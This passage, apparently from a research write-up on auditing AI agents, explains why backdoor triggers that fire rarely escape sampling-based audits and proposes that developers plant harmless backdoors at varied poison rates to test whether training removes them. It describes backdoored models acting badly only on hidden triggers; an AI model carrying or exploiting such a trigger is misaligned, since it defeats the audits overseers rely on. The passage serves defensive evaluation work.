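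Trying each prompt once can miss a trigger that works only occasionally. In the 4-billion-weight agent, the rare trigger worked on 1.8% of tries, so even an auditor who had guessed it would need about 165 independent tries for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once. An auditor learns even less from a clean result on ordinary prompts. If none of 300 ordinary prompts produces bad behaviour, the true rate on prompts of that kind could still be about 1%, and the rate on prompts with an untested trigger could be anything.

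Developers can also test their own training process by planting harmless backdoors in pretraining data at several poison rates, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Because developers know the triggers, they can measure which backdoors survive each stage of training and whether a search method finds them. The results would apply most directly to attacks that resemble the planted backdoors. In the agent study, two styles of poison with the same trigger, action and rate ended at 92.7% and 3.2%, so testing only the weaker style would have wrongly suggested that clean post-training removes backdoors.
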